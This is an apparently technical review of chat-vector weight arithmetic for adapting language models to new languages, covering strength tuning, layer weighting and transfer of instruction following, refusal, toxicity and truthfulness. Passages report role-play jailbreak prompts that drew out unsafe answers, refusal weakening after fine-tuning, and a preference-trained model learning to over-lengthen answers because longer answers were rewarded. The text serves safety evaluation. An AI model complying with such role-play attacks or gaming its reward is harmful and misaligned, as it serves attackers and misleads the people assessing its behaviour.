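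The best share was much smaller for Soro, a pair of Tajik models with 12 and 27 billion weights. In *Soro*, Liashkov, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and colleagues (2026) pretrained Google's Gemma 3 further on 1.9 billion tokens of Tajik and fine-tuned it on 40,000 teacher-style examples. They then took a weighted average of each result and Google's instruction-tuned Gemma 3, varying Google's share from 5% to 90%. About 20% worked best for both sizes. Accuracy on their six Tajik tests rose from 56.4% to 58.2% for the smaller model and from 62.3% to 63.8% for the larger.

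The two studies differ much as Chinese-LLaMA and Chinese-Alpaca do. The clinical model had no chat training of its own and needed a large share of Meta's chat vector. Soro could already converse in Tajik and needed only some of the general ability that Gemma had kept. A model that has had supervised fine-tuning will probably do well with less of the chat vector.

Liashkov and colleagues chose how much of the chat vector to add using only multiple-choice accuracy, which does not measure whether a model refuses harmful requests or answers in Tajik. This matters in practice because 100 schools in Tajikistan are piloting Soro. Adding a fifth of Google's chat vector is unlikely to restore much refusal by itself, and the teacher-style examples cover school subjects and cultural topics. The developers filter the model's output for sexual content, self-harm and hate.

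Shrinking the adaptation is not always a loss. *Task Vector Descent* (2026) tested models after continued pretraining and applied only part of the resulting weight change. The models regained more on other kinds of text than they lost on the text they had just trained on. This may explain why mixtures can outscore both of their ingredients, and it suggests a second number to tune:

$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta+a\,\delta+s\,\tau$$

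The chat vector method sets $a$ to 1, and averaging sets it to $1-s$, but a team can choose the two separately.

In a related experiment, Cao and colleagues added half of Llama 3.1's chat vector and half of the weight change from a medical fine-tune of Llama 3 to the Llama 3.1 base model. Compared with adding all of the medical change and no chat vector, this raised the IFEval score from 75.4% to 82.3% but lowered average accuracy on six medical subjects from about 90% to 84%. Lowering $a$ on an adapted model could similarly reduce accuracy in the new language or subject, so a team should test that accuracy at every setting.

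### Different strengths in different layers

If refusal and the habit of answering in English came from different layers, a team could weaken one and keep the other. *Layer-Aware Task Arithmetic* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing such a separation, although its goal was to isolate specialist skills such as mathematics. Its method has four steps.

1. Compute the chat vector, which they call the instruction vector.
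2. Take a model that someone fine-tuned from the chat model on a specialist task, and subtract the base model from it. This difference contains both the chat training and the task training.
3. Compute the cosine between the two differences in each layer.
4. Subtract the chat model from the specialist model to get the task change alone, and multiply each layer of it by a weight between 0 and 1. The layers with the lowest cosines get the largest weights. Add the result to the target model.

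In Gemma 2 9B, the layers least similar to the instruction vector mostly came after layer 20, especially between layers 26 and 30. Chen and colleagues suggest that earlier layers interpret the instructions and later layers produce the output.

This doesn't show that the early layers carry instruction following. The difference in step 2 is the chat vector plus the task change. If the two are at right angles in some layer, and the task change is $r$ times as long as the chat vector there, the cosine is

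$$\cos=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+r^2}}$$

A cosine of 0.95 therefore means that the task change is about a third as long as the chat vector. A high cosine shows that specialist training changed a layer much less than chat training did, but not whether the model would stop following instructions without the chat vector in that layer.

The benefit of the layer weights is also hard to separate from the benefit of a lower strength. When Chen and colleagues added mathematics and programming changes together to Gemma at strength 1, plain addition scored 72.5% on GSM8K and the layer-weighted version scored 83.2%. But the layer weights average only about a half, so plain addition at strength 0.5 is the fairer comparison. It scored 83.5% on GSM8K and 64.6% on HumanEval, a programming test, where the layer-weighted version scored 62.8%.

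Another experiment gives more reason to try layers separately. Chen and colleagues took a version of Llama 3 that had been trained by its developer to stop refusing, and computed how that training had changed the weights. The cosine was above 0.95 in about 90% of the pieces into which they split the model. They discarded the change in those pieces and subtracted the remaining tenth from chat models in five languages. For German, GPT-4's harm score for the answers, on a scale from 1 to 5, fell from 3.60 to 2.57. Changing a small part of the weights can evidently affect refusal, even in a language other than English.

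None of these experiments varies the chat vector's strength by layer. A team could test this by dividing the layers into three blocks and halving the strength in one block at a time. If halving the strength in one block restores the reply language and leaves refusal intact, that block is worth tuning. If reply language and refusal change together whichever block is halved, varying the strength by layer won't solve the problem.

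### Narrowing the search with a smaller model

Each strength requires a new merged model and a full round of tests, which can be slow for a large model. In *αTransfer*, Huang, Tam and colleagues (2026) searched for a strength on a small model and reused it on a larger one from the same family. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on the same four tasks, added the four weight changes together and tried 16 strengths up to 1.

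Combinations of strengths ranked in nearly the same order on the small model as on the larger ones, with rank correlations of 0.94 and 0.90 (1 means identical order). The strengths chosen on the smallest model gave the 4-billion-weight model an average accuracy of 76.0%, the same as searching directly on that model, and finding them took about a tenth of the time. On the 1.7-billion-weight model, they gave 74.6%, compared with 76.4% from a direct search. A short extra search on that model, starting from those strengths, closed this gap.

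The averages hide changes on individual tasks. On the 1.7-billion-weight model, the reused strength cut medical diagnosis accuracy from 85.7% to 80.8% while IFEval rose slightly. Refusal and reply language could likewise move in opposite directions, but the study tested neither. It also involved no continued pretraining, so a team using a chat vector would first have to pretrain the small model on the same text. That is worthwhile mainly for a very large model, and only to narrow the range of strengths.

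### Tuning on refusal and reply language together

The search below maximises helpfulness subject to requirements on refusal and reply language. Its numerical limits are starting points that a team should adjust to its own risks.

1. Collect tuning prompts in both English and the new language, with about 200 harmful and 200 harmless requests in each. Some of the harmless ones should resemble harmful ones. Set aside different prompts for the final test.
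2. Fix the limits before looking at any scores. For example, require at least 95% of answers in the prompt's language and at most 5% unsafe answers in every category of harm. Require also that the model decline no more harmless requests than the original chat model does in English.
3. Build models at strengths of 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2, and generate an answer to every prompt with each.
4. Record the language of each answer, whether it is unsafe and whether it declines the request. Huang and colleagues identified languages with Lingua, a language-detection program. Count a harmful prompt as handled properly only if the answer is both safe and in the right language.
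5. Discard every strength that breaks a limit, then choose the most helpful of the rest. If several are about equal, take one from the middle of the acceptable range. With 200 prompts, an unsafe rate of 5% has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so small differences should not decide the choice.
6. If no strength passes, try values between the best two, then lower strengths in one block of layers. If that fails too, put the adapted model through supervised fine-tuning in the new language and repeat the search, starting from a strength of 0.2.
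7. Test the chosen model once on the prompts set aside in step 1, because the best of several candidates tends to look better on the tuning prompts than it really is.

The search should test refusal in both languages because it can weaken differently in each. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026) examined chat models fine-tuned on harmless data in various languages. In the small Gemma 3 model whose safety drifted most, training on Hindi caused the most compliance with harmful requests in English, while training on Portuguese caused the most when the requests were in the training language.

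With these limits, Chinese-LLaMA fails at strength 1 because of its English replies and at 0.5 because of its unsafe answers. Chinese-Alpaca passes without the chat vector, though only barely on insults, and passes comfortably at 0.5. It also has the higher Vicuna score at 0.5, so a team would choose that setting. The team would still have to check how many harmless requests the model declines.

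## How well instruction following and reasoning transfer

Adding the chat vector at a strength of 1 gives the original chat model's weights plus the change from continued pretraining. If that change is tiny, the new model is almost the same as the chat model and should follow instructions. A good score is therefore stronger evidence of transfer after heavy continued pretraining than after light. The experiments below range from about half a million to 3.1 billion tokens of continued pretraining.

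### Traditional Chinese, Korean and rare programming languages

Huang and colleagues made the largest of these adaptations, the Traditional Chinese version of Llama 2 13B. They compared the chat vector with supervised fine-tuning on about 80,000 prompts and answers in Traditional Chinese. The scores, out of 10, are for answers to the Vicuna questions.

| Model before continued pretraining | Added afterwards | Score | Score with a system prompt |
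|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | Chat vector | 7.03 | 6.04 |
| Llama 2 | Fine-tuning | 6.13 | 5.50 |
| Llama 2 | Fine-tuning, then chat vector | 7.37 | 7.06 |
| Llama 2-chat | Fine-tuning | 6.46 | 5.89 |

The chat vector alone beat fine-tuning by 0.9 points without training on any Chinese conversations. GPT-4's grading probably favoured the fine-tuned models, which makes this result more convincing. Adding a system prompt lowered every score, and the model with only the chat vector dropped by a full point. Most chat products use a system prompt, so the last column is the better guide for them.

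The chat vector does not always beat fine-tuning, which scored higher on Chinese-LLaMA. The combination did best on both models.

The fine-tuning data contained no multi-turn conversations, so any skill at using earlier messages had to come from Llama 2-chat. The model that recalled "lightning bolt" in the conversation described earlier had both fine-tuning and the chat vector. A single conversation can't show how reliable that skill is.

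A separate test measured how much English ability the models retained, using versions of Llama 2 with 7 billion weights and different training data. On the English Vicuna questions, Llama 2-chat scored 7.91, the adapted model with the chat vector 7.04, and the adapted model with Chinese fine-tuning 1.64. On the Chinese questions, the three scored 5.23, 6.58 and 6.33. The chat vector kept most of the English ability and gave slightly better Chinese than fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model may have scored so low in English partly because it answered English questions in Chinese, as the grader also judged the use of language.

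Huang and colleagues also claim that the chat vector preserves knowledge, but their evidence is weak. On TMMLU+, a Traditional Chinese multiple-choice test covering 66 subjects, the adapted model scored 25.9% alone, 26.9% with the chat vector, and 27.3% with fine-tuning. These scores are all close to the roughly 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions, so we can't tell from them whether the chat vector made the model forget anything.

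Two smaller comparisons extend the result to another language and another model family. A Korean Llama 2 scored 6.08 with the chat vector, compared with 4.15 for a version fine-tuned in Korean. That gap is large, but it may be due as much to the second model's fine-tuning as to the chat vector. Breeze-7B scored 7.77 with half of Mistral's chat vector, compared with 7.34 for MediaTek's own chat version, a gap too small to mean much on this test.

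*No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?* (2026) provides more recent support. It describes further pretraining models on programming languages with hardly any public code, then adding a chat vector. The share of problems solved at the first attempt rose by 12% on average compared with the further-pretrained base models. The largest gain was 33%, for a Qwen3 model writing Gleam. The base models had no chat training, so the comparison shows that the vector helps but not how close the result comes to full instruction tuning.

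### New facts from a single invented document

Cao and colleagues tested whether models keep newly learned facts after the chat vector is added. They further pretrained the Llama 3.1 base models on a roughly 1,100-word biography of a fictional neuroscientist, Dr. Fantasy, then added the chat vector and asked the models 60 questions about him. The 70-billion-weight chat model graded the answers using the biography.

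| Benchmark (%) | 8B chat model | 8B new model | 70B chat model | 70B new model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New facts | 0.0 | 76.7 | 0.0 | 76.7 |
| IFEval | 71.5 | 73.9 | 87.7 | 90.8 |
| MMLU, general knowledge | 69.4 | 69.3 | 83.4 | 82.6 |
| GSM8K, mathematics in English | 84.4 | 83.0 | 95.4 | 95.2 |
| MGSM, mathematics in several languages | 68.8 | 61.6 | 87.0 | 87.0 |
| HumanEval, programming | 69.5 | 60.4 | 80.5 | 79.3 |
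| MBPP, programming | 70.4 | 71.4 | 84.9 | 82.6 |
| BFCL, calling software functions | 67.9 | 56.5 | 75.7 | 71.3 |

This is a more direct test of whether the two changes add than the transfer from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, because the adapted model had learned something that the chat model clearly lacked. Both effects survived, with each new model answering 46 of the 60 questions correctly and following instructions slightly better than Meta's chat model. But Cao and colleagues give no score for the further-pretrained model without the chat vector, so the size of the interaction is unknown.

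The adaptation was also extremely small. The 8B model trained for 125 steps on eight processors, with sequences of 512 tokens. If each processor handled one sequence per step, the model saw 512,000 tokens, about a six-thousandth of what Huang and colleagues used. It must have read the same biography several hundred times. Consistent with this, when asked where Dr. Fantasy was born, it repeated the passage about hills and forests almost word for word. The experiment shows that a model can still use memorised facts after the chat vector is added, but it is weak evidence about a model that has learned a whole language.

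Even this short training seems to have hurt performance somewhat. The donor pair was probably Llama 3.1's base and chat models. If so, adding the chat vector to the original base model would have reproduced the chat model exactly, and every loss in the table comes either from the continued pretraining (125 steps for the 8B model and 60 for the 70B model) or from variation between test runs. Cao and colleagues list test variation as a possible cause, along with imperfect transfer and not lowering the learning rate towards the end of training.

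The 8B model's drop on HumanEval amounts to about 15 problems on a test of only 164, and its score on the other programming test rose by a point. The 11-point loss in function calling is harder to dismiss, since the 70B model also lost 4 points. A function call has to be exact to work, and Jindal and colleagues' strict mathematics scores also fell when an exact format mattered.

### CantoneseLLM v2: adding the chat vector

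The most detailed recent test concerns Cantonese, which about 85 million people speak but mostly write only in informal settings. In *CantoneseLLM v2*, Cheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) further pretrained two Qwen3 base models on 784 million tokens of text. The smaller model has 8 billion weights. The larger, 30B-A3B, is a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 3 billion of its 30 billion weights for each token. Only 5.4% of the text was Cantonese from web crawls. Another 27.5% was written Chinese from web crawls, and 20.9% was English, which the team included to limit forgetting. The team trained each model on the collection nearly three times, for a total of 2.19 billion tokens.

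The team then added chat vectors and tested both models on HKCanto-Eval, a set of multiple-choice questions in five categories. The formula columns were calculated with the earlier formula, which assumes that the two changes do not interact.

| Category (%) | 8B official | 8B formula | 8B new | 30B official | 30B formula | 30B new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU in English | 81.1 | 80.2 | 80.0 | 86.7 | 86.1 | 80.7 |
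| CantoMMLU | 76.7 | 76.6 | 77.0 | 82.5 | 82.1 | 80.3 |
| Cultural | 57.9 | 63.1 | 66.7 | 68.7 | 71.0 | 70.2 |
| Linguistic | 39.5 | 44.5 | 41.5 | 57.0 | 58.5 | 55.0 |
| Academic and professional | 81.6 | 82.7 | 82.4 | 86.7 | 87.7 | 85.6 |
| Average | 67.4 | 69.4 | 69.5 | 76.3 | 77.1 | 74.4 |

The new 8B model beat Alibaba's official chat model by 2.15 points, a relative gain of 3.18%. Four-fifths of that gain came from the cultural questions, where continued pretraining had helped most. The average matches the formula almost exactly. This is a better test of the formula than the experiments with closely related Llama versions, because here the adaptation had changed the scores.

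The new 30B model scored 1.94 points (2.55%) lower than its official counterpart and scored below the formula in every category. Its largest loss was 6 points on English MMLU, where it had trouble ending about 4% of its answers. If all of those answers were marked wrong, and the official model would have answered the same questions with its usual accuracy, they explain about 3.5 of the 6 points.

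Cheng and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the router may have sent English tokens to experts that had since trained on Chinese and Cantonese. A software bug had also disabled the part of the training loss that spreads tokens evenly across experts. Logging which experts handle English and Cantonese text before and after the merge would show whether the routing changed.

### The unverified donor

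The 30B model's weaker result may also be due to the chat model used to make its chat vector. The 8B model's vector came from its own chat version, but the 30B model's came from Qwen3 30B-A3B Thinking 2507, a reasoning model that Alibaba released later. *Enemray* (2026), which applies the same arithmetic to Hassaniya, an Arabic dialect of Mauritania, states that the chat model must derive from the base model. Cheng and colleagues do not report whether Alibaba trained the Thinking model from the base weights they subtracted.

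The good scores do not settle the matter. In the full-strength sum, the base model's weights cancel:

$$\theta_{\text{cpt}}+(\theta_{\text{thinking}}-\theta_{\text{base}})=\theta_{\text{thinking}}+\delta$$

Here $\theta_{\text{cpt}}$ is the further-pretrained model and $\delta$ is the change from continued pretraining. If $\delta$ is small, adding it to the Thinking model gives a model close to the Thinking model, whether or not the Thinking model was trained from the base. Scores near the official ones would therefore not show that it was. New knowledge gained from $\delta$ would be better evidence, and the 8B model did gain some. The 30B model gained only 1.6 points on the cultural questions, which is too few to decide.

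Cheng and colleagues infer that continued pretraining barely changed the models, because the overall length of the weight vector shrank by less than 0.1%. But a vector can change direction without changing length, so this figure can understate how far the weights moved. A team that wants to reuse this donor should first run the cosine check described earlier on the donor's weights and the base model's.

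### The language of the reasoning

Qwen3 models can write a reasoning trace, which is working-out placed between special markers, before they answer. Cheng and colleagues gave four models a grade-school problem about selling duck eggs, written in Cantonese, and told them to use Hong Kong Cantonese. All four reached the right answer of 18 dollars, but the official 8B model and the one with the chat vector reasoned in Simplified Chinese. This can cause errors, because Simplified Chinese uses the same character for "only" and the counting word for eggs, while Cantonese writers use different ones. The model with the chat vector repeatedly used the wrong character in its Cantonese answer.

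The evidence on the larger model is mixed. The official 30B model wrote its trace for this problem in Cantonese, according to the paper's main description, but elsewhere the paper describes that model's traces as written Chinese. The new model began in Cantonese and slipped into formal written Chinese. At 8B, at least, the chat vector clearly carried over the donor's reasoning language, and 784 million tokens of local text did not change that. A multiple-choice score doesn't reveal this problem because it depends only on the final letter.

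### What the later training stages added and cost

Cheng and colleagues then trained both models in three more stages. The table gives the benchmark average, the mean length of the reasoning trace over eight test prompts, and each stage's GPU time.

| Stage | 8B score | 8B trace (tokens) | 8B hours | 30B score | 30B trace (tokens) | 30B hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official chat model | 67.4 | 491 | – | 76.3 | 1,042 | – |
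| Chat vector added | 69.5 | 468 | 0 | 74.4 | 1,442 | 0 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 49.0 | 26 | 47 | 61.9 | 158 | 107 |
| Preference training | 59.2 | 332 | 14 | 64.2 | 322 | 115 |
| Reinforcement learning | 62.8 | 232 | 441 | 73.2 | 155 | 1,256 |

Supervised fine-tuning on 74,865 examples, meant to teach translation, data curation and reasoning in Cantonese, seriously harmed the models. No large collection of Cantonese reasoning exists, so the team relied heavily on machine-translated traces, and many of the Cantonese ones were short. For the 8B model, they also removed the reasoning from a quarter of the examples to preserve its ability to answer without it. That model then left its reasoning block empty in 64.5% of its answers to a large set of prompts. The 30B model still reasoned but often failed to stop, and about a quarter of its benchmark answers reached the 16,384-token limit, typically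 because it repeatedly questioned a correct answer.

For preference training, a commercial model scored four answers to each prompt, and the team used pairs of better and worse answers for direct preference optimisation. This restored the reasoning block and about half of the 8B model's lost points. But the selection rule required the preferred answer to be longer, and the 30B model learned to write more than the prompt asked for. The benchmark instructions required only an option letter, and the 30B model complied in 99% of its answers with the chat vector, 70% after fine-tuning and 10% after preference training.

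The reinforcement learning stage rewarded answers that a program could check, first on arithmetic and then on six kinds of task, including programming and following instructions. The reward was

$$R=m\,g\left(\tfrac{1}{2}r_{\text{task}}+\tfrac{1}{2}r_{\text{other}}\right)$$

where $r_{\text{task}}$ measures correctness and $r_{\text{other}}$ averages three cruder signals, such as the length of the reasoning. The factor $g$ is 0 if the reasoning block is missing or malformed and 1 otherwise. The factor $m$ runs from 0 to 1 according to language and script. A correct answer to a Cantonese prompt that reasons in written Chinese keeps only a tenth of its reward, so the model cannot trade the language for accuracy. If the language had been one term in the sum, that trade would have paid.

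Both final models reasoned and answered in Cantonese on the sample problem. The three stages together took about 1,980 processor-hours, not counting three failed attempts at the larger size. The final models' benchmark averages were 6.7 and 1.2 points below those of the models with only the chat vector, and also below those of Alibaba's official models. The benchmark doesn't score reasoning in Cantonese or translation, so the averages miss some of what the team gained. A team that only needs correct answers in the local language should still be wary of fine-tuning on weak reasoning data.

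The order of the steps may matter. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned first and added the chat vector afterwards, so the vector could restore abilities that fine-tuning had weakened. Cheng and colleagues added the vector first, and fine-tuning then overwrote the reasoning ability the vector had added. *ELO* (2026) also describes adding a chat vector first, then fine-tuning on 31,000 examples split evenly between English and the target language. No one appears to have compared the two orders on a reasoning model.

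### Transferring reasoning alone

A chat vector from a reasoning model mixes reasoning with everything else that the developer taught. Zbeeb, Hammoud and Ghanem (2025), in *Reasoning Vectors*, tried to separate the two. They took two published versions of Qwen2.5 that had both trained on the same grade-school mathematics problems. One had learned through supervised fine-tuning, the other through group relative policy optimisation, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several sampled answers to each problem. Their vector is the difference between the two:

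$$v=\theta_{\text{RL}}-\theta_{\text{SFT}}$$

Subtracting one model's weights from the other's should largely cancel what both learned from the problems, leaving the effect of reinforcement learning. Zbeeb and colleagues added this difference, $v$, to Alibaba's official Qwen2.5 chat models at a strength of 1, and in some tests they also began the prompt with "Think step by step". The vector in *Enhancing Japanese Large Language Models with Reasoning Vectors* is instead the whole difference between a pretrained model and its post-trained version.

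| Test (%) | 1.5B alone | 1.5B with vector | 1.5B with vector and prompt | 7B alone | 7B with vector | 7B with vector and prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 45.1 | 47.7 | 50.0 | 55.3 | 58.9 | 60.3 |
| HumanEval | 54.9 | 57.1 | 59.2 | 76.8 | 79.3 | 80.5 |
| SciQ, science questions | 25.6 | 27.1 | 27.2 | 39.6 | 38.1 | 41.3 |
| BigBenchHard, logic and arithmetic | 6.7 | 16.9 | 19.0 | 27.3 | 28.2 | 28.7 |

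The vector itself usually adds only 1 to 4 points. The main reported gains also include the effect of the extra prompt, and the main comparison doesn't test the unmodified model with that prompt, so the prompt alone may account for part of the improvement. All results come from single runs.

The one large gain, the 1.5B model's rise from 6.7% to 16.9% on BigBenchHard, probably reflects the answer format. Three of the five tasks are multiple choice, and guessing on those alone would average about 11% across all five. The starting score was lower than that, which suggests that the scoring program could not read many of the model's answers. The 7B model, which started at 27.3%, gained less than a point.

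Zbeeb and colleagues also subtracted the vector from the 1.5B model, and its GSM8K accuracy fell to 33.4%. They take this as strong evidence that the vector carries reasoning ability. The evidence would be stronger with a control, such as subtracting a random vector of the same magnitude, because many changes to a small model's weights could lower its mathematics score. A vector from reinforcement learning on programming also raised GSM8K accuracy by 2.1%, which hints that these vectors carry something more general than mathematical skill. None of the target models had gone through continued pretraining, so the experiment doesn't show whether the reasoning ability would carry over to a model that had been trained further on a new language.

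### Which abilities transfer dependably

Instruction following transfers most reliably. It has transferred in Llama, Mistral and Qwen models, in several languages, and after as much as 3.1 billion tokens of continued pretraining. The main exceptions so far are the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen models of Jindal and colleagues, which gained almost nothing from each other's vectors. Models also seem to keep the knowledge they gained in continued pretraining after the vector is added, judging by the Cantonese cultural questions and the Dr. Fantasy biography.

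Mathematics and programming skills transfer less evenly than instruction following, so a good score in English does not guarantee one in the new language. Cheng and colleagues tested their 30B model partway through reinforcement learning, using the same problems in English and in Cantonese translation. It solved 63% of the mathematics problems in English and 38% in Cantonese, and 31% of the programming problems in English and 21% in Cantonese. On separate instruction-following tasks, it passed 46% in both languages. The model had already been through later training stages, so the gap does not measure the effect of the chat vector alone. The results do show that a model can follow Cantonese instructions as well as English ones while reasoning much worse in Cantonese.

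Exact output formats and function calls are even less dependable, at least in models of about 8 billion weights, so a team that needs them should test them directly. The model writes its reasoning trace in the same language as the donor, and the weight arithmetic does not change that. A chat vector also cannot supply a skill that the donor lacks. Alibaba's Qwen3 chat models could not translate between Cantonese and written Chinese, so neither could the models that received their chat vectors. Cheng and colleagues had to teach that skill by fine-tuning.

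## How well refusal and values transfer

Developers use the word "alignment" for several kinds of behaviour, and a chat vector could transfer some of them without the rest. One is refusal. Another is avoiding toxic text, meaning insults, slurs or threats, whether or not anyone asked for them. A third is truthfulness, which in the tests below means not repeating popular falsehoods. The fourth is judgement about requests whose best answer depends on context. For example, the question about a bank's changing passwords, described at the start, could come from a thief or from a customer who has lost access to an account.

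A model can do well on toxicity tests and badly on safety tests, because it can explain how to commit a crime in polite language. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned their Traditional Chinese version of Llama 2 13B on ordinary prompts and answers. Only about 4% of the model's continuations of toxic passages were toxic, but it gave unsafe answers to 37.5% of prompts about crime.

The chat vector studies described so far have tested the four behaviours very unevenly.

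| Behaviour | Tests on models with a chat vector | What these tests miss |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests | Chinese prompts in seven categories of harm, plus role-play prompts, on Llama 2 models | Other languages and newer models |
| Avoiding toxic text | Continuing toxic passages in Chinese and English; rating hateful and harmless sentences in seven other languages | Harmful answers in polite language |
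| Truthfulness | Multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions, in English and seven other languages | Invented facts in longer answers |
| Judgement in unclear cases | None designed for the purpose | Nearly everything |

### Refusal in Traditional Chinese

The main refusal test used the 1,400 Safety Prompts questions described at the start. Huang and colleagues converted them from Simplified to Traditional characters and generated one answer to each, choosing the most probable token at each step. GPT-3.5 judged the answers, with instructions that a response to an unsafe prompt should reject or disapprove of it. The table gives the percentage of answers judged unsafe. The first three columns of figures are for the Llama 2 base model after continued pretraining on Chinese, and the last is for Llama 2-chat after the same continued pretraining and fine-tuning.

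| Category | Fine-tuning only | Chat vector only | Fine-tuning, then chat vector | Llama 2-chat route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult | 66.0 | 13.5 | 7.5 | 13.0 |
| Unfairness and discrimination | 24.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 11.5 |
| Crime | 37.5 | 8.0 | 2.5 | 14.5 |
| Physical harm | 1.5 | 5.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Mental health | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Privacy and property | 15.5 | 6.5 | 6.0 | 11.0 |
| Ethics | 4.0 | 5.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
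| Average | 21.4 | 6.1 | 3.4 | 7.9 |

The chat vector greatly reduced unsafe answers in the insult, discrimination, crime and privacy categories. Adding it after fine-tuning cut the number from 132 to 15 for insult and from 75 to 5 for crime. The model that started from Llama 2-chat gave more unsafe answers than the model with the chat vector added after fine-tuning in every category except mental health, where neither gave any. Continued pretraining and fine-tuning had therefore probably weakened Meta's safety training, as they had weakened conversational ability.

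In the other three categories, the fine-tuned model was already safe on at least 96% of prompts, and the model with only the chat vector did slightly worse. The gap was largest on physical harm, where the model with only the chat vector gave 11 unsafe answers and the fine-tuned model gave 3. This may be because the danger in such prompts is often unstated, so the model has to infer it. *Testing and Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2024) found that the hardest category for ChatGPT across languages was "commonsense safety", where the text contains nothing openly violent and the reader must realise that someone could get hurt. The fine-tuning examples, which GPT-4 wrote, may have taught sensible advice in Chinese better than a vector from an English-centred model could.

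The comparison leaves out the original Llama 2-chat and the adapted model with nothing added, so it can't show how much of Meta's refusal training reached the new model. It also has no model given preference training in Chinese. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this and say it remains unclear whether a chat vector can fully replace that training. Their results show that the vector greatly improves on fine-tuning with general examples, which is an easier standard to beat than preference training.

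Role-play prompts, which try to draw out an unsafe answer by asking the model to act a part, were much harder to resist. On 1,000 of them, the unsafe rate was 46.6% with fine-tuning only, 32.1% with both fine-tuning and the chat vector, 31.3% for the Llama 2-chat route and 23.0% with only the chat vector. The model that looked safest on direct requests failed on about a third of these prompts. It did worse than the model with only the chat vector, perhaps because fine-tuning had made it more likely to do whatever a Chinese prompt asked.

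### Refusals that came back in English

The model with just the chat vector answered 62.6% of the safety prompts in Chinese, compared with 92.5% of the ordinary Vicuna questions. Like Chinese-LLaMA in the section on strength, it switched to English much more often on the safety prompts.

In one published example, four models were asked in Chinese how to obtain illegal drugs. The model with only the chat vector refused in English, the fine-tuned model with the chat vector refused in Chinese, and the two models without the vector listed sources. GPT-3.5, the judge, could mark the English refusal as safe because its instructions did not mention language.

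If the 62.6% figure covers the same 1,400 answers, about 876 of them were in Chinese. The model gave 86 unsafe answers in all, so even if every one was in Chinese, the unsafe rate among Chinese answers would be 9.8%, still less than half the rate of the model with only fine-tuning. But if the model had been made to reply in Chinese to the other 524 prompts, some of its English refusals might have become Chinese answers to harmful questions. A company that adds "always reply in Chinese" to its system prompt could therefore raise the unsafe rate without noticing, and Huang and colleagues did not test this.

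The two fine-tuned versions of the base model give a cleaner comparison because both answered almost entirely in Chinese. Without the chat vector, the model answered 99.9% of safety prompts in Chinese and gave unsafe answers to 21.4%. With it, the model answered all of them in Chinese and gave unsafe answers to 3.4%. This is the best evidence that a chat vector can produce refusals in a new language, although supervised fine-tuning had already taught the model to converse in Chinese.

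### Toxic text

Huang and colleagues measured toxicity with RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of unfinished passages from English web text. They used about 1,200 of the passages most likely to draw out toxic continuations and about 1,000 milder ones, both in English and in a Chinese translation by GPT-4. Perspective API, an automatic comment-rating service, scored each continuation's toxicity from 0 to 1, and scores of 0.5 or above counted as toxic.

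The paper labels the share of toxic continuations as a percentage, but entries such as 0.08 only make sense as fractions, because 0.08% of 2,200 continuations is fewer than two. The table here shows them converted to percentages.

| Model | Mean score, Chinese | Toxic, Chinese (%) | Mean score, English | Toxic, English (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted base model | 0.16 | 8 | 0.32 | 15 |
| Adapted base model plus chat vector | 0.07 | 1 | 0.08 | 2 |
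| Adapted base model plus fine-tuning | 0.09 | 4 | – | – |
| Llama 2-chat, pretrained further | 0.11 | 4 | 0.11 | 3 |
| Llama 2-chat, pretrained further and fine-tuned | 0.08 | 3 | – | – |

The chat vector gave the lowest toxicity scores in both languages. It cut the mean score by three-quarters in English and by a little over half in Chinese, where the adapted model was less toxic to begin with. The model may have started lower in Chinese because its Chinese training text included news, government reports and academic abstracts, or because Perspective API recognises less abuse in Chinese. Translation also changed the test, because GPT-4 often completed the unfinished passages as it translated them and the researchers then cut each one off at the second comma.

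Part of the improvement in the scores could come from conversational behaviour rather than a preference for civil language. A base model given half of an abusive sentence tends to finish it, while a chat model may treat the same text as a message and reply, usually with less abuse than the completed sentence would contain.

Yamaguchi and colleagues used a different method for Amharic, Bengali, Burmese, Gujarati, Sinhala, Tamil and Telugu. They machine-translated two collections of hateful and harmless statements, ToxiGen and ImplicitHate, and scored each model by how much more likely it was to produce the harmless ones, without having it write answers. Adding the chat vector raised the scores of both Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B above those of the original chat models, and often above those of ElChat, by up to 6 points.

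The improvement probably comes largely from the models learning each language rather than from transfer, because the original chat models also improved when the researchers pretrained them further on raw text in that language. A model that barely knows Burmese can't reliably give a hateful Burmese sentence a lower probability than a harmless one, whatever its developer taught it in English.

### Truthfulness

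Jindal and colleagues tested truthfulness with TruthfulQA, which has 817 questions on subjects such as health, law and finance where people commonly believe something false. The version they used gives the model a list of true answers $T$ and false answers $F$ for each question $q$, and calculates

$$\text{score}(q)=\frac{\sum_{a\in T}P(a\mid q)}{\sum_{a\in T}P(a\mid q)+\sum_{a\in F}P(a\mid q)}$$

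where $P(a\mid q)$ is the probability that the model gives to answer $a$. The final score is the average over all the questions, as a percentage. The table shows Llama 3 8B after different amounts of continued pretraining on news. The formula column adds the gain from Meta's chat training, 7.7 points, to the score of the adapted base model.

| News tokens | Adapted base model | Formula | Adapted base model plus chat vector | Chat model pretrained further |
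|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.94 | – | 51.67 (the original chat model) | 51.67 |
| 100 million | 47.64 | 55.37 | 56.13 | 51.80 |
| 500 million | 47.29 | 55.02 | 55.73 | 51.55 |
| 1 billion | 47.41 | 55.14 | 56.17 | 51.68 |

Training on news text raised the base model's score by about 3.5 points, with nearly all of the gain in the first 100 million tokens, and the chat vector added another 8.4 to 8.8 points. The combined score was within about a point of the formula's prediction at every amount of text, so the two effects added almost exactly here. The new model ended 4.5 points above Meta's chat model. The paper doesn't explain why training on news would make a model more truthful on this test.

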